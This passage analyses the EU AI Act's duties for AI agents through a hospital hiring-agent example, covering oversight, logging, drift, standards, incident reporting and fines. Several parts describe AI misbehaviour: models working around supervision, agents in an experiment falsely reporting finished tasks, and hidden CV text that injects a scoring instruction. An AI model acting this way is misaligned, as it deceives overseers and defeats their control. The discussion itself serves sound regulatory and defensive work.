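The hiring agent's risks in normal use include scoring older nurses lower and misreading foreign diplomas. A foreseeable misuse would be a hospital using the agent to decide which current staff to dismiss. Foreseeable misuse also includes interaction with other AI systems, and many candidates will have agents of their own. If a candidate's agent sends fifty slightly different applications, the hiring agent may treat them as coming from fifty different nurses.

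Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, the company can block duplicate applications, but it cannot make career sites publish accurate profiles.

According to Nannini and colleagues, the provider's risk management must also consider how autonomous the agent is. They relate this to the agent's "automation boundary", the line between actions it may take alone and actions that need a person. For example, the hiring agent could be allowed to search a career site on its own but not to reject a candidate without a person.

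### Data

Under Article 10, the data sets for training, validating and testing a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The provider must look for and correct biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must also suit the place and setting of use, so a test on American nurses' CVs would be weak evidence of how the agent treats applicants in Spain. The company may need data on ethnicity to find out whether the agent disadvantages an ethnic group. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added, permits the use of such data under strict conditions.

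Article 10's data rules are hard to apply to an agent that runs on another developer's language model, because the company building the agent has probably never seen the model's training data and cannot say how representative it is. Under paragraph 6, these rules apply only to the test data if a provider develops a system without training a model. A company that only wrote instructions and connected tools might rely on that paragraph, although its agent depends on a trained model. The wording can be read to cover or exclude such a company. Either way, the company fully controls only its own tests for bias.

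Article 10 also barely applies to what the agent reads after release. It sets quality criteria only for training, validation and test data, and the Act classes a CV or web page that the agent opens during a search as "input data". The company has to deal with false or outdated web pages through risk management and robustness measures.

### Documentation and logs

The provider must finish the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on open research problems, lists the documentation's main subjects as intended purpose, system design, data governance, risk management, human oversight, performance and monitoring after release. For an agent, a useful design description would name the model and its version, every tool, each tool's permissions and the limits on what the agent may remember. Smaller companies can use a simplified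 form.

Under Article 12, the agent must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Article 12 doesn't mention tool calls, but an agent's logs could hardly serve these purposes without them. Suppose a nurse complains about her rejection, and the agent had searched the web for her name and found a newspaper article about somebody else. Investigators could discover this from a log of each search, the page the agent opened and the change in her score, but not from her final score alone.

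Nannini and colleagues also want the log to record whether a user or the agent started each action. For the hiring agent, this would show whether a personnel officer or the agent decided to reopen a closed vacancy.

### Instructions for the deployer

The hospital cannot inspect the agent's inner workings, so Article 13 requires the company to supply instructions for use. These must state the agent's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known and foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, and the human oversight measures. Where appropriate, they also describe how well the agent performs for particular groups. They must list any changes the company had already planned at the time of the assessment and, where relevant, explain how the hospital can collect and interpret the logs.

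To meet this standard, the company would have to describe a specific weakness that its tests had found, such as "the agent often underestimates experience that candidates describe in Portuguese". "The agent may make mistakes" would be too vague. Few agent providers publish this kind of information today. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Nannini and colleagues cite, surveyed 30 agent products and found that fewer than 10 per cent of developers reported external safety evaluations.

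### Human oversight as part of the design

Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the agent, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or both. The measures must match the agent's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the agent must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

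The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, though two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent should wait for confirmation before taking an action that is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk, because reviewing it afterwards is not enough. They add that the agent can keep working on everything that doesn't depend on the answer. The hiring agent could hold back its rejections until a personnel officer releases them and keep searching for candidates in the meantime.

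This only works if the officer can make a real decision. An officer who receives 300 rejections at once and can approve them all with a single button will probably do so. Smaller batches, reasons for each score and warnings on close cases would make a real review more likely. The legal scholar Fink, cited by Nannini and colleagues, warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented.

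Stopping an agent safely also takes thought. Article 14 refers to a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". If the officer stops the hiring agent halfway through a batch of e-mails, some nurses will have a rejection and others will have heard nothing. A safe state would at least include a reliable list of which e-mail, if any, each nurse was sent.

An agent may also work around the controls. Nannini and colleagues give two reasons. The language model was trained on many accounts of people and machines evading supervision, and developers may have accidentally rewarded evasion during reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat whatever earns a high score. An instruction such as "always ask before rejecting anyone" is therefore not a sufficient safeguard, and they recommend external constraints. In the example, the mail server could block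 any rejection that the officer hasn't released.

Nannini and colleagues also cite an experiment by Shapira and co-workers, who attacked deployed agents that had access to e-mail and a computer's command line. Some agents reported that they had completed a task when the system's state showed they had not. The hospital's officer should therefore be able to check the mail server's records rather than rely on the agent's summary.

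### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and how it measured them. It is easy to measure whether the hiring agent reads a diploma correctly, but much harder to measure whether it picks the best nurses, because recruiters disagree and a hospital never learns how well the rejected candidates would have worked.

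A robust agent copes with errors and inconsistencies, including those caused by its interactions with people and other systems. If a career site changes its layout, the agent should detect that it can no longer find the candidates' qualifications, rather than treat the candidates as having none. If an agent keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later decisions.

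Cybersecurity matters more for an agent than for a simple scoring program because each tool the agent uses gives an attacker another way in. A job candidate could hide white text in a CV that tells the agent to give the highest score. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or outputs, and it specifically mentions inputs designed to make a model fail.

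Nannini and colleagues conclude that the provider must enforce the agent's permissions outside the language model. A written instruction not to delete files is not enough, because the model may not follow it or an attacker may override it. If the software that connects the agent to the files has no delete function, the agent cannot delete them through that connection. Similarly, an agent that summarises e-mails should have read-only access to them.

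This protects the hiring agent less well, since it needs to send e-mails to do its job. The company could limit it to addresses on the application forms, but a manipulated agent could still reject a suitable applicant. In a survey discussed by Nannini and colleagues, Kim and co-workers reviewed attacks on agents and found that current defences do not stop agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately hold. The hiring agent needs outside controls, but the company would also need to test how it responds to applications written to manipulate it.

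### Assessing behaviour that has not happened yet

The company assesses the hiring agent before release, but much of what the agent does will depend on later changes. Career sites change, candidates start using new agents, and a hospital may connect its own staff database to the agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* says the problem arises partly because a single actor rarely builds and operates the whole system, and concludes that agentic systems "strain" the Act's requirements.

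The company can define a range of acceptable behaviour and assess that, because the requirements don't oblige it to predict each step. The range would set which tools the agent may use, what it may do with each, how accurate it must be and when it must stop. The company can test the agent on altered websites, contradictory CVs and hostile messages. The assessment would then cover a new career site if the agent handles it within the tested limits, but it probably wouldn't cover the connection to the staff database unless the company had foreseen that connection.

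What the company knows about the underlying model partly determines how wide that range can be. The model's provider must supply documentation, and Nannini and colleagues expect the agent's provider to include the model's known limitations in its risk management.

### Drift that nobody can trace

An agent's behaviour can change even if the outside world stays the same. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the agent picks tools from a documented list or uses information from the current session, the provider can foresee the changes in behaviour and assess them before release. If the agent's model keeps training after release, the change may be a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered it. The hardest case is emergent drift, in which the agent finds new ways to combine its tools, accumulates memory that gradually changes its decisions, or develops ways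 around oversight.

The hiring agent's behavior could drift without any change to its model. Suppose it keeps notes on which candidates each hospital accepts. After six months, the notes list many accepted nurses from two colleges, and the agent has begun to prefer applicants from those colleges. Nobody chose this criterion, and the company never tested it.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot meet the Act's requirements, so providers are not allowed to place them on the EU market. They argue that the conformity assessment covers a certain range of behaviour, and that because an agent's answers vary somewhat from run to run, a provider needs records of its tools, memory and rules at each point to tell ordinary variation from a real change. Without these records, the provider cannot know whether the agent is still within the assessed range, so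 it cannot show that the agent meets the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy and robustness, or that its monitoring after release works. It also cannot tell whether a substantial modification has taken place.

The proposed remedy is for the provider to save regular versions of the agent's tool list, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the original assessment results, and set thresholds that trigger a review. Comparing the hiring agent's scores by college each month would probably have revealed its new preference.

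In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues described their conclusion as the current legal position, but after the Digital Omnibus it cannot apply before December 2027. It also covers only drift that the provider cannot trace, so the company could comply by deleting the agent's notes after each vacancy, or by keeping the notes and recording their effect on the scores.

A provider might counter that it can't be expected to use methods nobody has. Article 8 says providers must meet the requirements taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and Nannini and colleagues themselves write that no suitable methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems have yet been published. Article 9 also allows "probabilistic thresholds" in testing, so the legislators accepted that a system's behaviour will vary.

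This argument may help a provider whose measurements are imperfect, but it is much less convincing for one that cannot detect changes at all. Article 9 still requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and a provider that cannot measure the effects of long-term memory can sell the agent without it. Nannini and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems right for agents whose providers cannot trace drift, but it doesn't show that learning or memory is unlawful in a high-risk agent.

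### Harmonised standards

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, but they can still prove otherwise. The presumption starts only when the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to the standard. Before that, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law.

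The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a set of connected standards for high-risk AI. The table lists the main documents and their status in late 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Articles | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Reference in the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Sent out for comment in May 2026 |
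| Logs, transparency, human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Data quality and bias | 10 | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In development |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announces the first standard, says the standard will give companies "a clearer route to demonstrate conformity". Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July, three months before the Official Journal published the reference to it. Even with that reference, the standard helps the hiring agent's provider only with internal procedures. It doesn't specify how accurate the agent must be or when a person must approve a rejection.

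There is also a small legal doubt about whether the quality management standard gives rise to a presumption of conformity. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the high-risk chapter, but quality management is in Section 3. The new Article 40(2), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, mentions a presumption for both sections, so the legislators evidently wanted the standard to give rise to one.

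A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI that many companies already use, does not create the presumption. Nannini and colleagues explain that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the European standard deals with those to people outside it.

After missing two deadlines, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to speed up the most delayed drafts. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the final vote if the national members support a draft at the comment stage, and will then deal with any comments in the next version. The target was the end of 2026, but the catalogue entry for *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity draft, gives a publication date of 12 January 2027, with the Commission's review to follow.

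Despite the delay in standards, the hiring agent's provider can assess its own agent, but the provider of a biometric agent needs a notified body until it can apply standards for all the relevant requirements. If the standards are not published, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications, which create the same presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

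It is uncertain how much the standards will help with agents. Nannini and colleagues studied the working drafts of January 2026 and found that none used "agent" as a separate category, though the drafts do cover some relevant features. The risk management draft tells providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. The cybersecurity draft reportedly flags open-ended code execution as a risk and gives the example of an e-mail agent that needs only read access. Most of the drafts were confidential, so many of the paper's expectations about them are inferred from the Act.

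The Future Society's 2025 report was more pessimistic, concluding that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The faster procedure makes such gaps more likely in the first versions, because a good suggestion about agents made at the comment stage may have to wait for the second versions.

Outsiders have also found the work on standards difficult to follow. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters because the standards will largely determine what vague legal terms mean in practice.

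### The tests that Article 9 requires

Article 9 requires the provider to test the agent before release, with or without a standard. The tests are meant to find the best measures against risks and to ensure that the agent performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the other requirements. The provider can test at any time during development, but it must set its metrics and thresholds in advance so that it can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

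The Act doesn't set the thresholds itself. The hiring agent's provider might decide that the agent must read at least 99 per cent of nursing licences correctly, and that equally qualified men and women must receive nearly the same average score. The provider would then run the agent many times on the same applications, because its answers vary and a single good result is weak evidence. The provider should test the whole agent, including its tools, because a language model that ranks CVs fairly in a chat window may behave differently when it can also search the web and write to candidates.

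This duty to test is a condition for releasing the agent, so it is compatible with Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before release. The company can test the hiring agent on invented nurses for a year and then abandon it without breaching Article 9, but if it releases the agent, it needs evidence that it tested the agent properly.

An authority could therefore object in 2028 that the company had tested too little in 2027. But while the company tested the agent only on invented nurses, the Act did not regulate how it ran those tests or how securely it isolated the agent. This exemption would not cover tests on real applicants at a hospital, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions.

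## Which duties continue once the agent is running?

After release, the provider of a high-risk agent must keep checking that the agent meets the requirements, correct it if it doesn't, and report serious incidents. Some changes to the agent require a new conformity assessment. Organisations that use the agent must supervise it, keep its logs and stop using it if it becomes dangerous. Like the checks before release, these duties don't apply yet.

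### Changes that require a new assessment

A company that does its own conformity assessment of an agent doesn't have to repeat it at fixed intervals, whereas a notified body's certificate for an Annex III use lasts at most four years. Under Article 43(4), the company needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using the agent.

Under Article 3(23), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. New colours on the agent's control screen would not qualify, even if unplanned, because they would affect neither compliance nor the system's purpose. A yearly update of the nursing diplomas that the agent recognises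 would affect its accuracy, but it would not qualify if the company had planned for it in the initial assessment.

Article 43(4) is more specific about systems that continue to learn after release. The provider must have determined the changes and their effect on performance in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A statement such as "We may improve the agent from time to time" would not be enough. A useful plan would name the parts that may change, the tests the provider will repeat and the lowest acceptable results.

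The table applies these rules to four changes to the hiring agent.

| Change | New assessment due? | How certain? |
|---|---|---|
| The company replaces the underlying language model | Yes, unless the first assessment covered the replacement | Fairly certain if the company had no plan, uncertain if it had one |
| The company adds a tool that the documentation doesn't list | Depends on what the tool can do | Certain only in clear cases |
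| The agent builds up memory that alters its scores | Yes, if the effect exceeds what the company assessed | Likely, but the moment is hard to fix |
| The agent carries out a sub-task nobody foresaw | Probably not after a single occasion | Uncertain, especially if it happens repeatedly |

A new language model can change almost everything the company tested, such as how the agent reads diplomas and whether it scores men and women alike. The company could in theory conclude that the new model did not affect compliance if it found that the agent still meets every requirement, but this would save little work because it would have to repeat most of the original tests.

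It is less clear whether a company can plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. The company could state in the first assessment that it will adopt later versions from the same developer if they pass the same tests, which arguably makes the replacement a planned change under Article 3(23). A strict authority could reply that nobody can plan for the behaviour of an unreleased model. The developer may also update the model on its own servers without asking the company. That changes the agent too, so the company should agree with the developer to keep the version fixed until the company has tested the next one.

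The effects of new tools vary more than those of new models. A tool that reads free interview slots from a calendar would hardly affect compliance. A tool that searches social media would bring in new personal data, new sources of bias and a new route for attackers, so adding it would almost certainly be a substantial modification if the company hadn't assessed it. A translation service falls in between, because it could misstate a foreign nurse's qualifications. If the hospital makes a substantial modification by adding a tool, it becomes the provider under Article 25 and has to do the assessment.

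The text of the Act suggests that an agent's memory can modify it even when nobody decides to change anything, though the company might argue that it has modified nothing. Article 43(4) treats what a system learns after release as a change, but one that needs no new assessment if the provider determined it beforehand. Article 12 also requires logs that help to reveal substantial modifications, which would make little sense if these could happen only when a company installed an update.

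The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it's unclear whether the phrase covers an agent that stores notes while its model stays the same. But the general definition covers any change to the system, and the notes are part of it. It's harder to tell when the notes start to affect compliance, because if they shift the scores slightly every week, there may be no obvious day when this happens. The company could set a threshold in advance, for example by requiring a new assessment whenever the average score of any group of applicants moves by more than two points.

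An agent may take on an unforeseen sub-task without any change to the system. Suppose it cannot confirm a nurse's last job, so it writes to her current employer for a reference, and the employer learns that she wants to leave. This could do her serious harm, but the agent's model, tools and instructions are the same. Its intended purpose hasn't changed either, because the provider's materials define that. The company would have to treat the letter as a possible fault and correct it. If the company decided to keep reference requests as a feature, that would be a change to the system and could be a substantial modification. An authority might also argue that an agent which regularly sends such letters is no longer the agent that the company assessed.

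Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers as still to come.

### Agents released before the rules apply

Article 111(2) exempts agents that are already on the market when the high-risk rules start, until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that a company that lawfully sold one unit before then may keep selling the same type and model without any certification, as long as the design stays the same. New customers can therefore buy an exempt agent for years.

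Suppose the software company releases the hiring agent on 15 November 2027 and updates it every month. The rules for recruitment start on 2 December. That month, the company corrects the wording of some e-mails. In January it lets recruiters sort the shortlist by distance, and in February it makes the agent faster. None of these updates looks like a significant change in design, so the agent stays exempt. In March the company wants to replace the language model and let the agent reject candidates without approval. The March version would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, and the company would need to complete a conformity assessment before releasing it.

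The Act doesn't define a significant change in design, but recital 177 of the original Act describes it as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This comparison is hard to apply to the agent of November 2027, which never went through a conformity assessment in which the company could have planned later changes. The company therefore can't easily rely on the exception for planned changes, and whether an update counts as a significant change depends mainly on how much it affects matters such as accuracy, bias and human oversight.

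Small updates can also add up. Article 111(2) doesn't specify whether to compare the March version with February's or with November's. Recital 39 supports comparing it with November's, since it ties the exemption to a design that "remains unchanged". Comparing each version only with the one before it would let a company rebuild an entire agent in twelve small steps without ever having to comply.

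The exemption gives companies a reason to release agents by 1 December 2027 and then avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make the agents safer. Many agents will probably lose it fairly soon, though, because they run on another company's language model and developers regularly withdraw old models. An agent for public hospitals may also fall under the 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

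### Monitoring and correction by the provider

Article 72 requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its life, to check whether the agent still meets the requirements. Waiting for complaints is not enough. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, such as the agents that candidates use to write their applications.

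The monitoring follows a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. For the hiring agent, the plan might include monthly scores by age and sex, the number of rejections that personnel officers overturn, and the number of applications with hidden instructions. The hospitals hold much of this information, so the company should specify in its contracts what they will send and how often.

The Commission had to prescribe a template for these monitoring plans by February 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit the monitoring to their own organisations. If the Commission publishes the guidance on time, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use it before the rules start to apply.

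If the company has reason to think that the agent doesn't comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately repair the agent, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it. The company must inform distributors and, where applicable, the hospitals. A software recall can mean disabling the copies customers already have, which is easy if the agent runs on the company's servers and much harder if hospitals have installed it on their own servers. If the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must also investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

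### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the hospital, as the deployer, must use the agent according to the instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An assistant who needs the director's permission to overrule the agent would lack that authority. The hospital must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, so it should not give the agent a ten-year-old job description.

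The hospital must monitor the agent according to the instructions for use. If it has reason to think, even without proof, that using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. A hospital that depends on the agent for all its recruitment will find suspending it difficult, so it needs staff who can still process applications by hand.

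Both the company and the hospital must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if that is appropriate to the agent's purpose. If nurses have a year to challenge a rejection in court, six months would hardly be long enough. Data protection law may set a different period. With an online agent, the company will probably hold the records of searches and scores, while the hospital holds the records of e-mails that left its mail server. Investigators may need both to reconstruct what happened.

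Some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use the agent. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, and of private organisations that provide public services, for all Annex III uses except critical infrastructure. It also requires it of anyone who deploys a system for credit scoring or for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to do this assessment for the hiring agent, but an ordinary software firm that uses the same agent to hire programmers would not.

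The hospital's assessment must describe:

- the process in which it will use the agent, and for how long and how often
- the groups of people the agent is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them
- how people will oversee the agent
- what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The hospital sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a form that the AI Office is to develop. It can refer to its data protection impact assessment for points already covered there. It must update the information when any of it changes. If the agent starts writing to nurses' employers, the hospital should therefore revise its assessment of the risks, even if the company doesn't need a new conformity assessment.

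### Oversight at hundreds of actions an hour

Suppose the hiring agent takes 400 actions an hour, such as opening profiles, reading applications, saving notes and sending messages. A personnel officer who checked every action would have nine seconds for each and would make 3,200 decisions in an eight-hour day. Few people could do this attentively, so a hospital that claimed to work this way would not have effective oversight.

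The Act doesn't require the officer to review all 400 actions, and most of them pose little risk. If 20 of them are rejections or other messages that affect a candidate, the officer has three minutes for each. The officer can oversee the rest by watching for unusual patterns, such as a sudden fall in the scores of foreign nurses, and by reading a sample of the logs.

Sampling finds common errors but often misses rare ones. If one action in 100 is faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fault. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is only 3 per cent. An agent that takes 3,200 actions a day would make the rarer error about once every three days, and the officer would usually miss it. For rare errors with serious consequences, the hospital needs a control that works before the action takes effect, such as the mail server's block on unreleased rejections.

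A second AI system could help with monitoring by reading all 3,200 log entries and passing the suspicious ones to the officer. It could not replace the officer, because Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to natural persons. The hospital would also need to know how often the second system misses a fault, especially if both systems run on the same language model and so might make the same mistakes.

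The agent should therefore take consequential decisions no faster than the available competent people can oversee them. Under Article 26(3), the hospital may organise its own staff, but only to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. If the instructions require a person to review each rejection and the hospital has one officer for 1,000 rejections a day, it must hire more officers or slow the agent down. The hospital should also check how often officers disagree with the agent. If they never do, the agent may be excellent, or the officers may not be reading its proposals.

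### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

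The hiring agent is most likely to cause a breach of fundamental rights, for example by scoring nurses lower because of their age. If a personnel officer approves an unlawful rejection because of the agent's biased score, that can still be a serious incident, because the definition covers breaches an AI system causes indirectly.

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. It must do so as soon as it has established that the agent caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely, and within these limits:

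| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is, broadly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. If hospitals in five countries use the same agent and it rejects older nurses in all of them, the company may have only two days to report the problem. That period can start when a hospital notices the problem, before the company has heard of it. The hospital must inform the company immediately, and then the authorities. The company would be wise to give its customers a reporting address that staff also check at weekends. The company can send an incomplete report first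 and add the rest later.

After reporting, the company must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the agent in ways that could affect a later study of the causes until it has told the authorities. An ordinary update could easily destroy evidence by overwriting the agent's memory or replacing the model version that made the mistake. The company can meet both this rule and its duty to act immediately by switching the agent off and saving a complete copy before repairing anything.

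Article 73's reporting duty covers only high-risk systems. If a coding agent deletes a company's customer database, its provider has no duty to report under it, however large the loss. Providers of models with systemic risk have separate incident duties. Article 73 also applies only to systems "placed on the Union market", which leaves a small gap. A company that builds a hiring agent purely for its own vacancies puts it into service without placing it on the market. As the deployer, it would still have to inform the authority under Article 26.

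The Commission had to publish guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. According to its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, it opened a draft with definitions and practical examples, along with a reporting form, for comment until 7 November 2025. In its summary, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In August 2026, a year after the legal deadline, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft on its web page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The draft also covers how to judge whether an AI system caused an incident and when a provider counts as aware of it. Both points will matter for agents, because their mistakes may come to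 light only after many further steps.

### Who enforces the rules

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules. They can demand a provider's documentation and its training and test data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. The table uses some high-risk agents as examples to show how the European Parliament and Council divided the work between these authorities and the AI Office in July 2026.

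| Agent | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises its deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| Hiring agent from the developer of its model, or from the same group | AI Office | National authority, unless the deployer belongs to the same group |
| Hiring agent built into a very large online platform | AI Office | National authority, unless the deployer belongs to the same group |
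| Credit-scoring agent that a bank has built for its own loans | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |

A very large online platform is one that the Commission has designated as such under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. A professional network with a built-in hiring agent could be one.

This division has a practical disadvantage when something goes wrong. Suppose a model developer with a legal representative in Ireland sells its own hiring agent to a hospital in Spain. The developer reports a serious incident to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the Irish authority. The Spanish authority will hear of the incident from the hospital, if the hospital has noticed it. A national authority that suspects the developer of a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will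 act.

When an agent is built on another company's model, the company that built the agent may not have the information national authorities need. If an authority still cannot get information about the model after making every effort, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This is probably the most useful link between national and EU supervision, since so many agents run on models from a few developers.

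The AI Office can order the providers it supervises to give it access to a system, explain how the system works, and preserve data. It can also inspect their premises in the EU, and it can accept their promises to comply and make them binding. The legislators wrote that the Commission should give the AI Office enough staff for these tasks, including people with deep technical expertise, but the amendment doesn't specify how many.

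### Fines

A provider that breaches its duties under Article 16, which include the conformity assessment and corrective action, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and so can a deployer that breaches Article 26. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and since 2026 also for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a small company with a turnover of €40 million can be fined at most €1.2 million. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover.

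The list of breaches in Article 99(4) omits Articles 27, 72 and 73. If the hiring agent's provider has no procedure for reporting incidents, it breaches its duty to have a quality management system, which is on the list. If it has a good procedure but fails to report an incident, the penalty depends on each member state's rules. By contrast, the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises under Article 75c for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to them. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until a company obeys an order.

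Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies. A public hospital that lets the hiring agent run without supervision could therefore face a large fine in one country and none in another.

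## What must people be told when an agent acts?

An agent that deals with people must normally identify itself as AI, whether or not it is high-risk. Article 50 of the AI Act has required this since 2 August 2026, even for an agent that only books restaurant tables. From December 2027, people affected by high-risk agents will have further rights, including a right to have certain decisions explained.

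### The duties in Article 50

| Duty | Who owes it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are interacting with AI | Provider | The interaction is obviously artificial |
| Mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable | Provider | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input |
| Tell people that an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is in use on them | Deployer | Law enforcement only |
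| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | A lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| Disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A person has reviewed the text and somebody has editorial responsibility for it |

The other duties also have exceptions for law enforcement. Several duties can apply to one agent, and a company that builds an agent for its own use can have both the provider's and the deployer's duties. The maximum fines for breaching these duties are the same as when providers and deployers of high-risk systems breach Articles 16 and 26.

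The most detailed explanation is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. These guidelines are final, unlike the draft guidelines on high-risk classification, but they are not binding.

Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the grace period for marking the output of systems released before August 2026 expired on 2 December 2026. It never covered the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI. According to the European Commission, the exemption for older high-risk systems doesn't cover the transparency duties in Article 50. A hiring agent released in November 2027 may therefore avoid a conformity assessment for years, but it must tell people that it is an AI as soon as it is released.

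### When an agent must identify itself

Article 50(1) covers systems intended to interact directly with people. The European Commission interprets interaction broadly. It can take place by e-mail or telephone, the agent may start it, and one message and one reply are enough. Information must be able to flow both ways, so a spam filter doesn't qualify. The interaction must also be direct. If an employee properly reviews an AI draft and sends it to a customer, the customer is dealing with the employee. If the employee could have stepped in but didn't, the duty to inform the customer still applies.

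The disclosure duty covers an agent if it can interact with the person instructing it or with others it meets during a task, for example when it makes a booking or negotiates a contract. Providers often can't predict when an agent will meet a person. In that case, the Commission wants them to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instructions, so that it identifies itself whenever it is reasonably likely to meet someone, including someone acting for a company.

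The guidelines require the agent to disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The second requirement is sensible, since a landlord who receives an enquiry will want to know who is asking. But it goes beyond the wording of Article 50(1), which only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system, so a provider could contest a fine based on this requirement alone. The Commission leaves open whether the agent must give its user's name, or whether "a private customer" would be enough for a simple price enquiry.

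The notice is due by the start of the first interaction with each person. The European Commission thinks one prominent notice will usually be enough, with reminders in riskier situations such as financial advice or conversations with children. The agent must also identify itself if somebody asks what it is or seems confused about it. Its own user should get a notice at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when the agent asks for authorisation or reports a result.

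A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough to tell people they are dealing with an AI, and neither is a watermark they can't see. Calling the agent an "assistant" is too ambiguous, because assistants can also be human.

### What counts as obvious

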